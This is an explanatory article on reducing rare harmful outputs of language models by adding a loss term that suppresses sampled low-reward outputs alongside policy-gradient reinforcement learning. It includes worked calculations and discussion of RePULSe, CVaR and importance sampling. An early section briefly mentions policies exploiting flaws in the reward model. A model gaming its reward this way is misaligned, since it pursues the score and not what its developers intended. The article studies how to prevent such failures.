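# Training language models by suppressing sampled low-reward outputs alongside policy-gradient updates

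## Why policy-gradient training leaves rare bad outputs in place

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an output, a scorer grades it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This works well for raising the average score but much less well for removing outputs that are both bad and rare, because the update acts mainly on what the model writes during training, and the model hardly ever writes those outputs. Several methods therefore add a second term to the training loss that directly lowers the probability of low-reward outputs, often with the help of another model trained to find them. The fullest example is RePULSe, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) tested on small models in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs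 in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*.

Rare failures matter because current deployments produce so many outputs that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may still occur thousands of times a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety-tuned models keep such behaviours. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when the researchers drew 10,000 outputs per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

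The exact percentages may be unreliable because an automatic judge decided which outputs were harmful. With 10,000 draws per request, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag at least one output for about 63% of requests, even if none were harmful. The developers also combined several training methods, so identifying which step left the bad outputs in place requires examining the update itself.

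### Policy, reward and return

A language model reads a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It computes a score for each token, called a logit, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum so that the resulting probabilities add up to one. The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so the language model is a policy p(s | x), where x is the prompt and s the output. An action can be either a single token or the whole output. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for the whole output, since the reward arrives only at the end.

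The reward r often comes from a reward model, a separate network that assigns a single number to each output, given its prompt. Developers train it on pairs of outputs in which people have marked the one they prefer. In mathematics and programming, a simple check can replace the reward model, such as comparing the output with an answer key or running unit tests. This kind of reward is called a verifiable reward.

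Chasing reward alone tends to spoil the text. Zhao and colleagues list the usual damage: policies that exploit flaws in the reward model, degenerate outputs, and a loss of variety. The standard remedy is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model p₀, and make a deduction from the reward:

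R(s) = r(s) − κ · log( p(s | x) / p₀(s | x) )

R is the return, and the coefficient κ sets the size of the deduction. The return falls by 2.3κ for an output that has become ten times likelier than it was under the reference model, and rises by 4.6κ for a bad output whose probability training has already cut to a hundredth. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many codebases for training on verifiable rewards now switch this penalty off.

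### One update, with four outputs

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. Its aim is to raise the expected return, and a standard identity turns the gradient of that quantity into an average over outputs that the model itself samples:

gradient = average over s from p of [ (R(s) − b) · ∇log p(s | x) ]

Here ∇log p(s | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of s fastest. The number multiplying it, the advantage, sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. Subtracting the baseline b means that an output counts as good or bad relative to what one would expect on that prompt. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of the model's outputs always sum to one, which makes ∇log p average to zero over outputs sampled from the model. A good baseline also makes the gradient estimate much less noisy.

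Ahmadian and colleagues describe two baselines that need no extra network. One is a moving average of all returns so far. The other, the leave-one-out baseline, requires several outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's return with the mean return of the others. Excluding an output from its own baseline keeps the two independent, so the gradient estimate is unbiased.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant about a late parcel, and the model writes four replies.

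| Reply | Return | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Clear and correct, in other words | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Vague | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Insulting | −4 | 4 | −8 |

Averaged over the four replies, the update adds one unit of ∇log p for each clear reply and subtracts two units for the insult. The vague reply has a positive return but no effect on the update, because its return equals the mean of the other three.

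If a decent reply that scores 4 replaces the insult, the advantages become +1.33, +1.33, −2.67 and 0. The update now discourages the vague reply. The insult does not enter the calculation, although the model can still produce it.

The two most widely used extensions of this scheme are PPO and GRPO. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), computes the ratio between an output's new and old probability and clips the objective so that moving this ratio outside a narrow band brings no further gain. It usually computes advantages with a second trained network, the critic. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does not use a critic. It samples a group of outputs for each question (64 in that work), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the KL penalty, the four replies in the table would get advantages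 of about +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63.

More complex algorithms do not always outperform plain policy gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues found that plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets. The choice of algorithm matters even less for rare outputs, since PPO and GRPO, like plain policy gradient, learn from outputs that the policy, or a very recent version of it, has sampled.

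### How little a rare output receives

A policy-gradient update corrects an output directly only when the model samples it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event of probability μ appears about once per 1/μ ordinary samples. If the model gives a bad output once in 10,000 replies and each update uses a batch of 250, about one update in 40 includes a direct correction. Once training has reduced the rate to one in a million, only about one update in 4,000 does. Training therefore corrects a bad output less often as it makes that output rarer.

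With right-or-wrong rewards, all the outputs in a GRPO group can get the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and the question contributes no gradient apart from the KL term. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes this for questions the model always solves or never solves. If one output in 10,000 is bad, over 99% of groups of 64 contain no bad output. *Rewarding the Unlikely* keeps a buffer of samples with nonzero advantage and updates only when the buffer is full. This avoids wasted updates, but the model must still sample a bad output before training can suppress it.

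Larger batches reduce sampling noise, but they don't increase the average effect of a rare bad output on the update, which is small. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient with exact gradients, where every possible output enters each update weighted by its probability, so there is no sampling noise. They took two reward functions that disagree only about a set of improbable outputs, and trained one policy on each from the same starting point. If the set is improbable enough at the start, the two policies stay close throughout training. If the insult is that improbable, the trained policy would be nearly the same whether the reward model rated it as terrible or fine.

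That result has two limits. First, "improbable enough" is a severe condition, because the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. With feature vectors of length one, a disagreement of 1 in reward and a tolerance of 0.01, it is about 9 in 10 million after one unit of time and 4 in 100 billion after two. Second, the theorem measures closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This distance barely moves when an output falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The theorem therefore supports the claim that rare outputs hardly steer training, but it does not rule out that they become rarer.

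An earlier theorem relates the same weakness to the spread of rewards. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt shrinks towards zero when the standard deviation of the reward across the model's outputs is small, whatever the average reward. The same holds for PPO. They were concerned with prompts on which the model's outputs are uniformly poor, and found many of these in three of seven text-generation datasets. The gradient also shrinks on a prompt where nearly every output is good. If a bad output scores one point lower than a good one and appears once in 10,000 draws, the standard deviation is about 0.01.

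Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt whose rewards vary little still contributes little compared with the others. Razin and colleagues also tried raising the learning rate, adjusting the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus to keep probability spread out, and judged these inadequate. Supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of given outputs, did not have the same problem, because its gradient need not vanish while there is still something to learn.

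### A second term in the loss

The suppression term is supervised fine-tuning run backwards. It takes outputs that one does not want and lowers their log-probability, whether or not the policy would have sampled them. In the form that Zhao and colleagues use, the combined loss for a prompt is

L = L_RL + α · (average over s from σ of log p(s | x))

L_RL is the policy-gradient loss, the negative of the expected return. The target distribution σ concentrates on low-reward outputs, and the suppression weight α sets how much the second term counts. Training minimises L, so the plus sign pushes the log-probability of those outputs down. With α = 0 the method is ordinary reinforcement learning again. Written as a direction of movement for the parameters, the update is

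average over s from p of [ (R(s) − b) · ∇log p(s | x) ] − α · (average over s from σ of ∇log p(s | x))

Zhao and colleagues define σ in terms of the current policy, so it shifts as the policy learns and keeps its weight on the bad outputs the policy is still relatively likely to produce. However, each update treats σ as fixed and differentiates only log p.

The second average must be taken over σ because ∇log p averages to zero over the model's own outputs, so drawing outputs from p and suppressing them all equally would have no effect on average. Sampling exactly from σ is infeasible for a real language model, so RePULSe trains a second model, the proposal, to approximate σ.

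### Decay rates in a model with two outputs

A policy with only two possible outputs shows how much difference the second term can make. Suppose one output is good, with reward 1, the other is bad, with reward 0, and there is no KL penalty. Let p be the probability of the bad output, and let θ, the policy's only parameter, be the logit of the bad output relative to the good one. Then p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and dp/dθ = p(1−p).

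The expected reward is 1−p, and its slope in θ is therefore −p(1−p). Following the exact gradient in very small steps gives dθ/dt = −p(1−p), where time t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. To get the speed of p itself, multiply by p(1−p) once more:

dp/dt = −p²(1−p)²

While p is small, the second factor is close to one and the solution is roughly p = 1/(t + 1/p₀), where p₀ is now the bad output's starting probability, so p falls only as 1/t. The decay is this slow because p is squared. One factor of p comes from the softmax and would be harmless alone, since a steady push on the logit would then shrink p by a steady percentage. The other is the weight that the expected gradient gives to the bad output, which equals how often the model would sample it, so the push weakens as p falls.

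Now add the suppression term, and assume that σ puts all its weight on the bad output. The slope of log p in θ is 1−p, so the term contributes −α(1−p) to the movement of θ, and the equation becomes

dp/dt = −p(1−p)²(p + α)

Once p is well below α, the dynamics are close to dp/dt = −αp, so p decays exponentially. The push on the logit no longer depends on how rare the bad output has become. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.000001, a factor of 10,000, takes about ln(10,000)/α ≈ 9.2/α time units. At α = 0.1 that is about 92 (91 with the small terms included), compared with about 1,000,000 for policy gradient alone.

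| Fall in bad-output probability | Policy gradient alone | With suppression, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 900 | 22 |
| 0.001 to 0.0001 | 9,000 | 23 |
| 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 90,000 | 23 |
| 0.00001 to 0.000001 | 900,000 | 23 |

Each further tenfold reduction in a bad output's probability takes ten times as much ordinary training as the last. Raising the learning rate or the penalty does not change that pattern, although a reward gap of 100 instead of 1 cuts the million units of training to 10,000. In a real model, as Zhao and colleagues point out, changes that punish low reward more heavily usually lower average performance.

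The slow tail also occurs with more than two outputs. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with exact gradients and a separate logit for every action, the shortfall in expected reward shrinks at a rate of 1/t. It also proves a matching lower bound, so a better analysis could not establish a faster rate. (Using a separate logit for each of the two outputs above would halve both columns of the table and leave their ratio unchanged.) An entropy bonus makes convergence exponential in this setting, but the policy converges to a softmax distribution that gives every output, including the bad ones, some positive probability.

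The table is an illustration, and it favours suppression in two ways. It assumes a perfect supply of bad outputs at every step, and its time units leave out the computation needed to find them. If only a fraction f of the outputs drawn for suppression are bad, and the rest are good outputs pushed down by mistake, the suppression term's push on θ in the two-output model shrinks from α(1−p) to α(f−p). At f = 0.1, the same reduction in p takes about 860 units instead of 92, which is still far less than a million. If f falls to p, as happens when the outputs are drawn straight from the policy without filtering or reweighting, the push is zero.

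The other favourable assumption is that outputs share no parameters, so that nothing the model learns about one output carries over to another.

### Corrections that arrive indirectly

In a real language model, the probability of an output can fall even if the model never samples it. According to Zhao and colleagues, this can happen because training raises the probability of other outputs, which leaves less for the rest, or because it lowers the probability of similar outputs and the change generalises.

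The first route, normalisation, is strongest early in training. If updates raise the joint share of good outputs from 60% to 90%, the share of all other outputs falls from 40% to 10%, and a typical bad output becomes four times rarer even if no update targets it directly. When the good outputs already hold 99.99%, raising one of them mostly takes probability from other good ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives this effect for single tokens. Raising a sampled token lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's probability, so the logit of a token with a probability of one in 10,000 barely changes. Lowering a sampled token redistributes its probability among the other tokens, again in proportion to their probabilities. An update that makes a vague reply less likely therefore also makes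 the insult slightly more likely.

The two-output calculation already includes this route. With the expected reward as baseline, the bad output's samples contribute a share 1−p of the expected push on θ, and the good output's samples contribute the remaining p. At p = 0.01, 99% of the correction therefore comes from the 1% of samples that are bad. With a baseline of zero, a bad sample with reward 0 contributes nothing, so the good samples produce the entire push. The total expected push is −p(1−p) in both cases, so normalisation changes which samples produce the correction but does not remove the 1/t decay.

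Generalisation from other outputs can suppress a rare bad output more than its own samples do. Shang and colleagues give an exact formula for policies in which each output has a feature vector and outputs with similar vectors move together. The change in an output's logit is the sum of its own contribution and one from every other output. Its own contribution is its probability times its advantage times the squared length of its vector. Each other output contributes its probability times its advantage times the overlap between the two vectors. Suppose all vectors have length one, and an insult has a probability of one in a million and an advantage of −1. The insult's own contribution is −0.000001. A curt reply with a probability of one in a thousand, an advantage of −0.5 and an overlap of 0.6 with the insult contributes −0.0003. Penalising the curt reply therefore lowers the insult's logit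 300 times as much as penalising the insult itself.

Overlap with a good output can also push up the probability of the bad one. For example, a frank but useful reply with a probability of 0.1, an advantage of 0.01 and an overlap of 0.3 contributes +0.0003, which exactly cancels the benefit. Whether generalisation helps depends on whether the outputs that resemble the bad one are also bad, and on whether the model still produces them.

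That last condition makes the decline slow again. As training removes the curt replies, they become rare too and contribute less and less to suppressing the insult. Something like this is unavoidable in long outputs, because a model almost never writes the same hundred-word reply twice, so training can only act on families of similar replies. For such outputs, p in the calculation is better read as the probability of the whole family. The family is much more common than any one member, so direct corrections continue for longer, but they diminish by the same rule. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) also supports a similar conclusion. It derives the same 1/T rate over T updates for policies with shared linear features, with constants that in the worst case make the wait exponentially long. Shared parameters can therefore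 shorten the million time units considerably, but the theory gives no figure for a real network, so the size of the remaining gap has to be measured by experiment.

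## Deciding which outputs to suppress

The suppression term lowers the probability of outputs drawn from the target distribution σ, so the definition of σ determines what training removes. Zhao and colleagues tried two definitions. The exponential target multiplies the policy's probability for each output by a factor that grows as the reward falls:

σ(s | x) = p(s | x) · exp(−β · r(s)) / Z

The tilt strength β sets how fast that factor grows. The threshold target keeps only the outputs with a reward below η, in the proportions in which the policy produces them:

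σ(s | x) = p(s | x) / Z if r(s) < η, and 0 otherwise

In both formulas, Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the shop's assistant has only three possible replies to the question about the late parcel. The last four columns show each reply's share of the target.

| Reply | Probability | Reward | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | η = −5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.989 | 4 | 94.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
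| Useless | 0.010 | 0 | 3.2% | 2.3% | 0% | 90.9% |
| Insulting | 0.001 | −6 | 1.9% | 93.5% | 100% | 9.1% |

At β = 0.3, about 95% of the target σ falls on the good reply, so the suppression is weak, though not harmful on average. If each reply has its own logit, the term moves that logit by −α times the reply's share of σ minus its probability under p. The good reply's share is slightly below its probability, so its logit rises a little. The insult's logit falls, but about 50 times more slowly than at β = 1. With real samples, nearly all of them good replies, noise could easily be larger than this effect.

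### Why the target follows the current policy

If σ were defined without the current policy p, it would spread over every string that scores badly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish that the model would never write.

Building the target on the starting model p₀ instead would also keep out the gibberish, but the target would not adjust as training changes the policy. Suppose two insults both score −6 and have starting probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. Training cuts the first to 0.00001 and leaves the second unchanged. A target built on p₀ still puts 91% of the two insults' combined weight on the first, while one built on the current policy puts 99% on the second. In a few tests by Zhao and colleagues, targets based on p₀ performed worse. The drawback of using the current policy is that σ keeps changing, so the proposal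 that supplies the samples needs continual training.

### Setting the tilt strength

Under the exponential target, the odds of drawing a bad output rather than a good one are

odds under σ = odds under p · exp(β · reward gap)

The clear reply starts out 989 times as likely as the insult, and their rewards differ by 10. The two replies therefore get equal weight at β = ln(989)/10 ≈ 0.69, so the target favors the clear reply at β = 0.3 and the insult at β = 1.

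β appears only as a multiplier of the reward gap, so its effect depends on the reward scale. If one reward model's scores are ten times as spread out as another's, it needs a tenth of the β. Zhao and colleagues generally got their best results with β between 5 and 30, and used smaller values with the reward model that had the wider scale. Raising or lowering β during training did not improve their results.

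The rarer a bad output is, the larger β must be. If training has cut the insult's probability to one in a million, β = 1 puts only about 2% of the target's weight on it, and most of the weight is back on good replies. In the earlier model with two outputs, the fast exponential decay therefore lasts only until p reaches roughly exp(−β · reward gap), and then the slow 1/t decay returns. With a reward gap of 10, that level is about 5 in 100,000 at β = 1 and about 2 in 10^22 at β = 5. The β values that worked best in the experiments are large enough to make this limit irrelevant for a gap of that size.

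Large values of β cause different problems. If two equally likely insults score −6 and −5, the worse one gets 2.7 times as much weight at β = 1 and 148 times as much at β = 5. Training then does little to suppress the milder insult until the worse one has become much rarer. A large β can also lead the term to suppress a decent answer when every reply to a prompt is acceptable, because the weights must still sum to one. If the replies score 5 and 4, most of the weight can fall on the reply that scores 4.

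### Setting the threshold

The threshold target avoids that last problem, since it is empty when nothing scores below η. But this also makes it hard to learn from, because when bad replies are rare, most groups of samples contain none and so provide no signal for training the proposal. With the exponential target, a curt reply still gets more weight than a friendly one, so training can shift the proposal towards curt replies first and then towards insults. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is why the exponential target did better in their limited tests. They also note that the threshold target's weights don't depend on how far below η an output scores. With η = 1 in the table, the useless reply gets ten times the weight of the insult because it is ten times as common.

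In their main experiments, they therefore trained with the exponential target and used η only to count bad outputs. They chose η by reading outputs at different scores to find a score below which most were egregiously bad. In the first setting, the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM generated up to 20 tokens. Nearly all rewards fell between −5 and 5, with extremes around −7 and 7, and they set η at −5. In the second, a Llama model with one billion parameters generated up to 100 tokens. Rewards usually ranged from −10 to 10, and they set η at −7.

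Zhao and colleagues accept that these conservative thresholds miss some undesirable outputs. A higher threshold would catch more, but it would also count many nonsensical or irrelevant replies as bad, since these tend to score low without being harmful. The measured rate of bad outputs therefore includes only the worst cases. For example, a nasty reply that scores −4 in the first setting counts as acceptable.

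The best threshold for training may differ from the one used to count bad outputs. In a preliminary test with the smaller model, Zhao and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward of every output below a threshold. Penalising all outputs below −3 reduced the share of outputs below −5 more than penalising only those below −5 did. (The paper prints these numbers without their minus signs.) They suspect that generalisation explains this. The policy also samples outputs between −5 and −3 more often than outputs below −5.

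Using one threshold η for all prompts is also a problem because it may pick out insults on one prompt and ordinary replies on another. The standard loss for training a reward model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 3 to every score on one prompt would fit the training data equally well. This shift would not change the exponential target, because the added constant cancels in Z, but it could completely change the threshold target.

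### The suppression term as a penalty on the reward

Zhao and colleagues show that, if the samples come from the policy itself, adding the suppression term is equivalent on average to changing the reward. Write φ(s) for the factor that multiplies p in the target: exp(−β · r(s)) for the exponential target, and 1 or 0 for the threshold target. Then σ(s | x) = p(s | x) · φ(s)/Z, and an average over σ becomes a weighted average over p:

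average over s from σ of ∇log p(s | x) = average over s from p of [ (φ(s)/Z) · ∇log p(s | x) ]

Putting this into the combined update gives

average over s from p of [ (R(s) − (α/Z) · φ(s) − b) · ∇log p(s | x) ]

This is ordinary policy gradient with a penalty of (α/Z) · φ(s) subtracted from the return. The penalty depends on the prompt because Z is the average of φ over the policy's outputs for that prompt. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, Z is 0.43 for the three replies in the table. The penalty is 0.004 for the clear reply, 0.23 for the useless reply and 93.5 for the insult.

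For the threshold target, Z is the total probability of bad outputs, so each bad output receives a penalty of α/Z. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 10 when one output in a hundred is bad and 100,000 when one in a million is. Because the penalty is inversely proportional to Z, the suppression push in the two-output model did not weaken as bad outputs became rare.

The equivalence holds only on average, and a training run estimates that average from samples. In the earlier example, about one update in 4,000 contains a bad output. That update includes a penalty of 100,000, and the others include none. The average penalty per sample is 0.1, as intended, but the standard deviation is about 100. A proposal that regularly produces bad outputs can give the same average push in small, frequent steps.

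The trainer also has to estimate Z from the samples. If it draws five replies from the policy in the table, all five are the clear reply 94.6% of the time. In those cases, self-normalised importance sampling assigns all of the target probability to the clear reply, although its true share at β = 1 is 4.2%.

Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler version that leaves out Z and subtracts α · exp(−β · r(s)) from the reward. It worked best with β between about 0.3 and 1, far below the 5 to 30 that worked well for RePULSe. Without division by Z, the penalty can grow without limit. For a reward of −6, the exponential factor is 403 at β = 1 and about 10^13 at β = 5.

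### Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

Researchers were changing the reinforcement learning objective to give more weight to bad outcomes long before RePULSe. According to *CurveRL* (2026), that literature has found no risk measure that is best in general, and the choice reflects the designer's attitude to risk. The two common options are exponential utility and conditional value at risk.

Exponential utility is closely related to the exponential target. Its objective can be written as

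−(1/β) · log( average over s from p of exp(−β · r(s)) )

This approaches the average reward as β approaches zero and the lowest possible reward as β grows. The average inside the logarithm is Z, and differentiating the formula gives the suppression term divided by αβ. On average, RePULSe with the exponential target therefore maximises the expected return plus αβ times this risk-averse objective. By the same calculation, the suppression term for the threshold target minimises α times the logarithm of the total probability of bad outputs. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses exponential utility with the opposite sign, so its objective moves towards the highest reward and encourages exploration.

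Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return of the worst few per cent of outcomes. The usual training method draws a batch, keeps, say, the worst 5%, and gives each of these an advantage equal to its return minus the return at the cut-off. The cut-off moves as the policy changes.

Because the tail is a fixed fraction of outputs, it fills with acceptable ones as the bad ones become rare. If one output in a million is bad, only one in 10,000 of the worst 1% is bad. In the two-output model, optimising the worst 1% makes the push 100 times as strong as under ordinary policy gradient once p is below 1%, but p still falls only as 1/t. The last tenfold reduction in the earlier table would take 9,000 time units, compared with 900,000 for ordinary policy gradient and 23 for a suppression term with perfect samples.

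In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) identified two practical problems with CVaR training. It discards 95% to 99% of each batch at the usual settings, and it can ignore successful behaviour, which they call blindness to success. They demonstrated the second problem in a maze with a longer, safe path to the goal and a short path past a zone that is guarded in 20% of episodes, with a penalty averaging 32 points. An agent trained on the worst 5% of episodes took the safe path in up to half the episodes in a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%. In most training steps, the worst episodes all had a return of −32, equal to the cut-off, so every advantage was zero and the agent learned nothing.

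The same failure can occur with right-or-wrong rewards when every answer in the tail is wrong. RePULSe avoids it because its policy-gradient term still uses the full range of the policy's outputs, and its suppression term does not subtract a cut-off, so equally bad outputs still lose probability.

Greenberg and colleagues' own remedy starts with the whole batch and gradually narrows to the worst episodes, while a second mechanism makes difficult conditions, such as a guard in the maze, more frequent. Only the two mechanisms together found the safe path in the maze. In a driving simulation, they reduced the penalty in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. Zhao and colleagues note that the sampler needs some condition that the trainer can adjust to produce bad outcomes. A language model answering a fixed prompt has no such condition, so RePULSe trains a proposal instead.

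In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied the gradual narrowing to GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Their method samples one completion for each prompt in a batch and trains on the completions with the lowest returns across all the prompts. The settings they compared kept between 20% and 40% of the batch at the end. Selecting across prompts concentrates training on difficult prompts and may do little about a rare bad reply to an easy one.

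The evaluation also included difficult prompts. When GPT-2 had to continue very negative film reviews in a positive tone, the average sentiment score rose from −1.16 with ordinary training to −0.44 with suppression. This gain is uncertain because the standard deviations across three training runs were 0.37 and 0.51, respectively. The evidence on toxicity is firmer. On one set of toxic prompts, the non-toxicity score rose from 1.69 to 2.06, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.06. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly on the film reviews, from 44.3 to 47.4.

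A more recent method, from *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), calculates CVaR separately for each prompt. A small network is trained to predict the reward cut-off from the prompt and the chosen tail fraction. For a 5% tail, each output scoring above the predicted cut-off moves the prediction up by one unit and each output scoring below it moves it down by 19, so the prediction settles where 5% of outputs score below it. The policy also takes the tail fraction as an input, so a user can make the model more or less cautious without retraining. Liu and colleagues report that, in tests on models up to Llama-3.1-8B, one such policy performed almost as well as policies trained for a single tail fraction. All the training samples still come from the policy, so a reply with a probability of one in a million remains almost absent from the data whatever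 tail fraction is chosen.

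## Finding low-reward outputs once the model rarely produces them

The suppression term needs low-reward outputs at every update, but the policy rarely produces them once training has improved it. Sampling from the policy still takes the least extra work, since the policy-gradient term already requires those samples. A stored set of bad outputs takes some effort to collect. Training a second model to produce them takes the most compute, because that model has to generate text and learn throughout the run. Which source a developer needs depends mainly on how rare the bad outputs are and whether the developer knows in advance what they look like.

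### Reweighting samples from the policy

Samples from the policy follow p, but the suppression term calls for an average over the target σ. Self-normalised importance sampling corrects for the difference by giving the samples unequal weights. It works with samples from any proposal q:

1. Draw K outputs for the prompt from q.
2. Give each output the raw weight p(s | x) · φ(s) / q(s | x), where φ(s) is the target's reward factor, exp(−β · r(s)) for the exponential target.
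3. Divide each raw weight by the sum of all K, so that the weights add up to one.
4. Average ∇log p over the K outputs with these weights, and use the result in place of the average over σ.

The unknown constant Z would divide every raw weight by the same amount, so it would cancel in step 3. If the proposal is the policy itself, p/q is 1 and the raw weight is φ(s). The table shows two groups of four samples from the policy at β = 1.

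| Output | Reward | Raw weight | Share | Reward | Raw weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.05 | 0.01% | 3 | 0.05 | 7% |
| Second | 2 | 0.14 | 0.03% | 2 | 0.14 | 20% |
| Third | 1 | 0.37 | 0.09% | 1 | 0.37 | 53% |
| Fourth | −6 | 403 | 99.86% | 2 | 0.14 | 20% |

In the left group, nearly all the weight goes to the bad output, as it should. The right group has no bad outputs, but its weights must still sum to one, so 53% of the suppression goes to an acceptable answer that scores 1. At β = 5, that answer would receive about 99%.

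The harm from one such group is small. The answer that scores 1 is below average, so with a leave-one-out baseline the policy-gradient term already pushes it down by 0.33 units of ∇log p, and suppression at α = 0.1 adds 0.05. The benefit in the other group is also small, since policy gradient pushes the bad output down by 2 units and suppression adds 0.1. Once the policy has produced a bad output, ordinary training already pushes it down strongly, and the suppression term contributes little. The method still needs a source of bad outputs for the many groups that contain none.

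In the two-output model from the first section, suppose β is large enough for any bad output in a group to take all the weight. For small p, about a fraction K · p of groups contain a bad output. The average push from the suppression term is then about α(K − 1)p, compared with p from policy gradient. (The factor is K − 1 rather than K because the term pushes the good output down in groups without a bad one.) With five samples per prompt and α = 0.1, correction is 1.4 times as fast as in ordinary training, but its speed still falls in proportion to p. The last tenfold reduction in the earlier table would take about 640,000 time units instead of 900,000.

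The exact suppression term would give a very rare bad output an enormous penalty whenever it appeared. Self-normalised weights cannot do that, because no output can receive more than the total weight. The estimate is therefore biased, and the bias is large when K is small and bad outputs are rare.

Sampling from the policy is enough as long as bad outputs appear in a fair share of groups, as wrong answers often do in training on difficult mathematics. A developer can also draw many more samples and keep only those with rewards below the threshold, which is rejection sampling from the threshold target. According to Zhao and colleagues, existing work on adversarial training uses some version of this method to find bad outputs. If a sample falls below the threshold with probability p, finding each bad output takes about 1/p samples, so the number needed grows as training makes bad outputs rarer.

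### Stored negatives

The trainer can reuse a stored low-reward output without generating anything new. It computes the output's log-probability under the current policy and pushes it down. In research on unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model, developers usually assemble a "forget set" beforehand and train against it. A fixed set may be enough to remove a leaked phone number or a specific passage of text.

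For a broad category such as insults, the set gets out of date because training may remove the stored insults and leave others that nobody wrote down. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that methods that learn from a fixed collection of preferred and rejected answers may not generalise to bad outputs that are missing or scarce in the data.

Importance weighting can correct part of this, but it cannot add insults that the stored set lacks. If the stored outputs came from an earlier version of the policy, q in step 2 is that version and p is the current one, so the weight shifts to stored insults that the current policy is still relatively likely to write.

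### Samples from a trained proposal

The shop's assistant from the previous section shows how the weights work when the samples come from RePULSe's trained proposal. Suppose the proposal has learned to produce the insult 60% of the time, and a group of five samples matches its probabilities exactly.

| Reply | Probability under p | Probability under q | Raw weight per sample | Samples | Total share |
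|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.989 | 0.2 | 0.091 | 1 | 4.2% |
| Useless | 0.010 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Insulting | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.672 | 3 | 93.5% |

The shares equal those of σ at β = 1, although the proposal is still a poor match for σ. Without reweighting, 20% of the suppression would have fallen on the clear reply. The ratio p/q also gives almost no weight to any gibberish the proposal produces that has a tiny probability under the policy p.

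Reweighting becomes less reliable as outputs get longer, because p/q is a product over tokens. If p/q is 10% higher per token for one of two equally bad replies, that reply has about seven times the weight of the other after 20 tokens and about 14,000 times after 100. One sample then has nearly all the weight, however many the trainer has drawn. The proposal must therefore match the target closely, and even more closely for longer outputs.

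At each step, RePULSe draws a few outputs per prompt from the proposal. It uses them first to update the proposal and then, with their importance weights, to compute the suppression term for the policy. It computes the policy-gradient term from a separate set of samples drawn from the policy. Each group of samples contained five outputs for each of 50 prompts in the SmolLM experiments, and four outputs for each of 20 prompts in the Llama experiments.

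### Why coverage matters

Training the proposal requires a measure of its distance from σ, and the KL divergence can be taken in either direction:

KL(σ ‖ q) = average over s from σ of log( σ(s | x) / q(s | x) )

KL(q ‖ σ) = average over s from q of log( q(s | x) / σ(s | x) )

Suppose the target divides its probability equally between insults and false promises of a refund. If the proposal produces insults 99% of the time and false promises 1% of the time, KL(σ ‖ q) is 1.61 and KL(q ‖ σ) is 0.64. If it produces a false promise only once in a million samples, KL(σ ‖ q) rises to 6.2, while KL(q ‖ σ) rises only to 0.69. KL(q ‖ σ) cannot exceed 0.69 in this example, even if the false promises disappear altogether.

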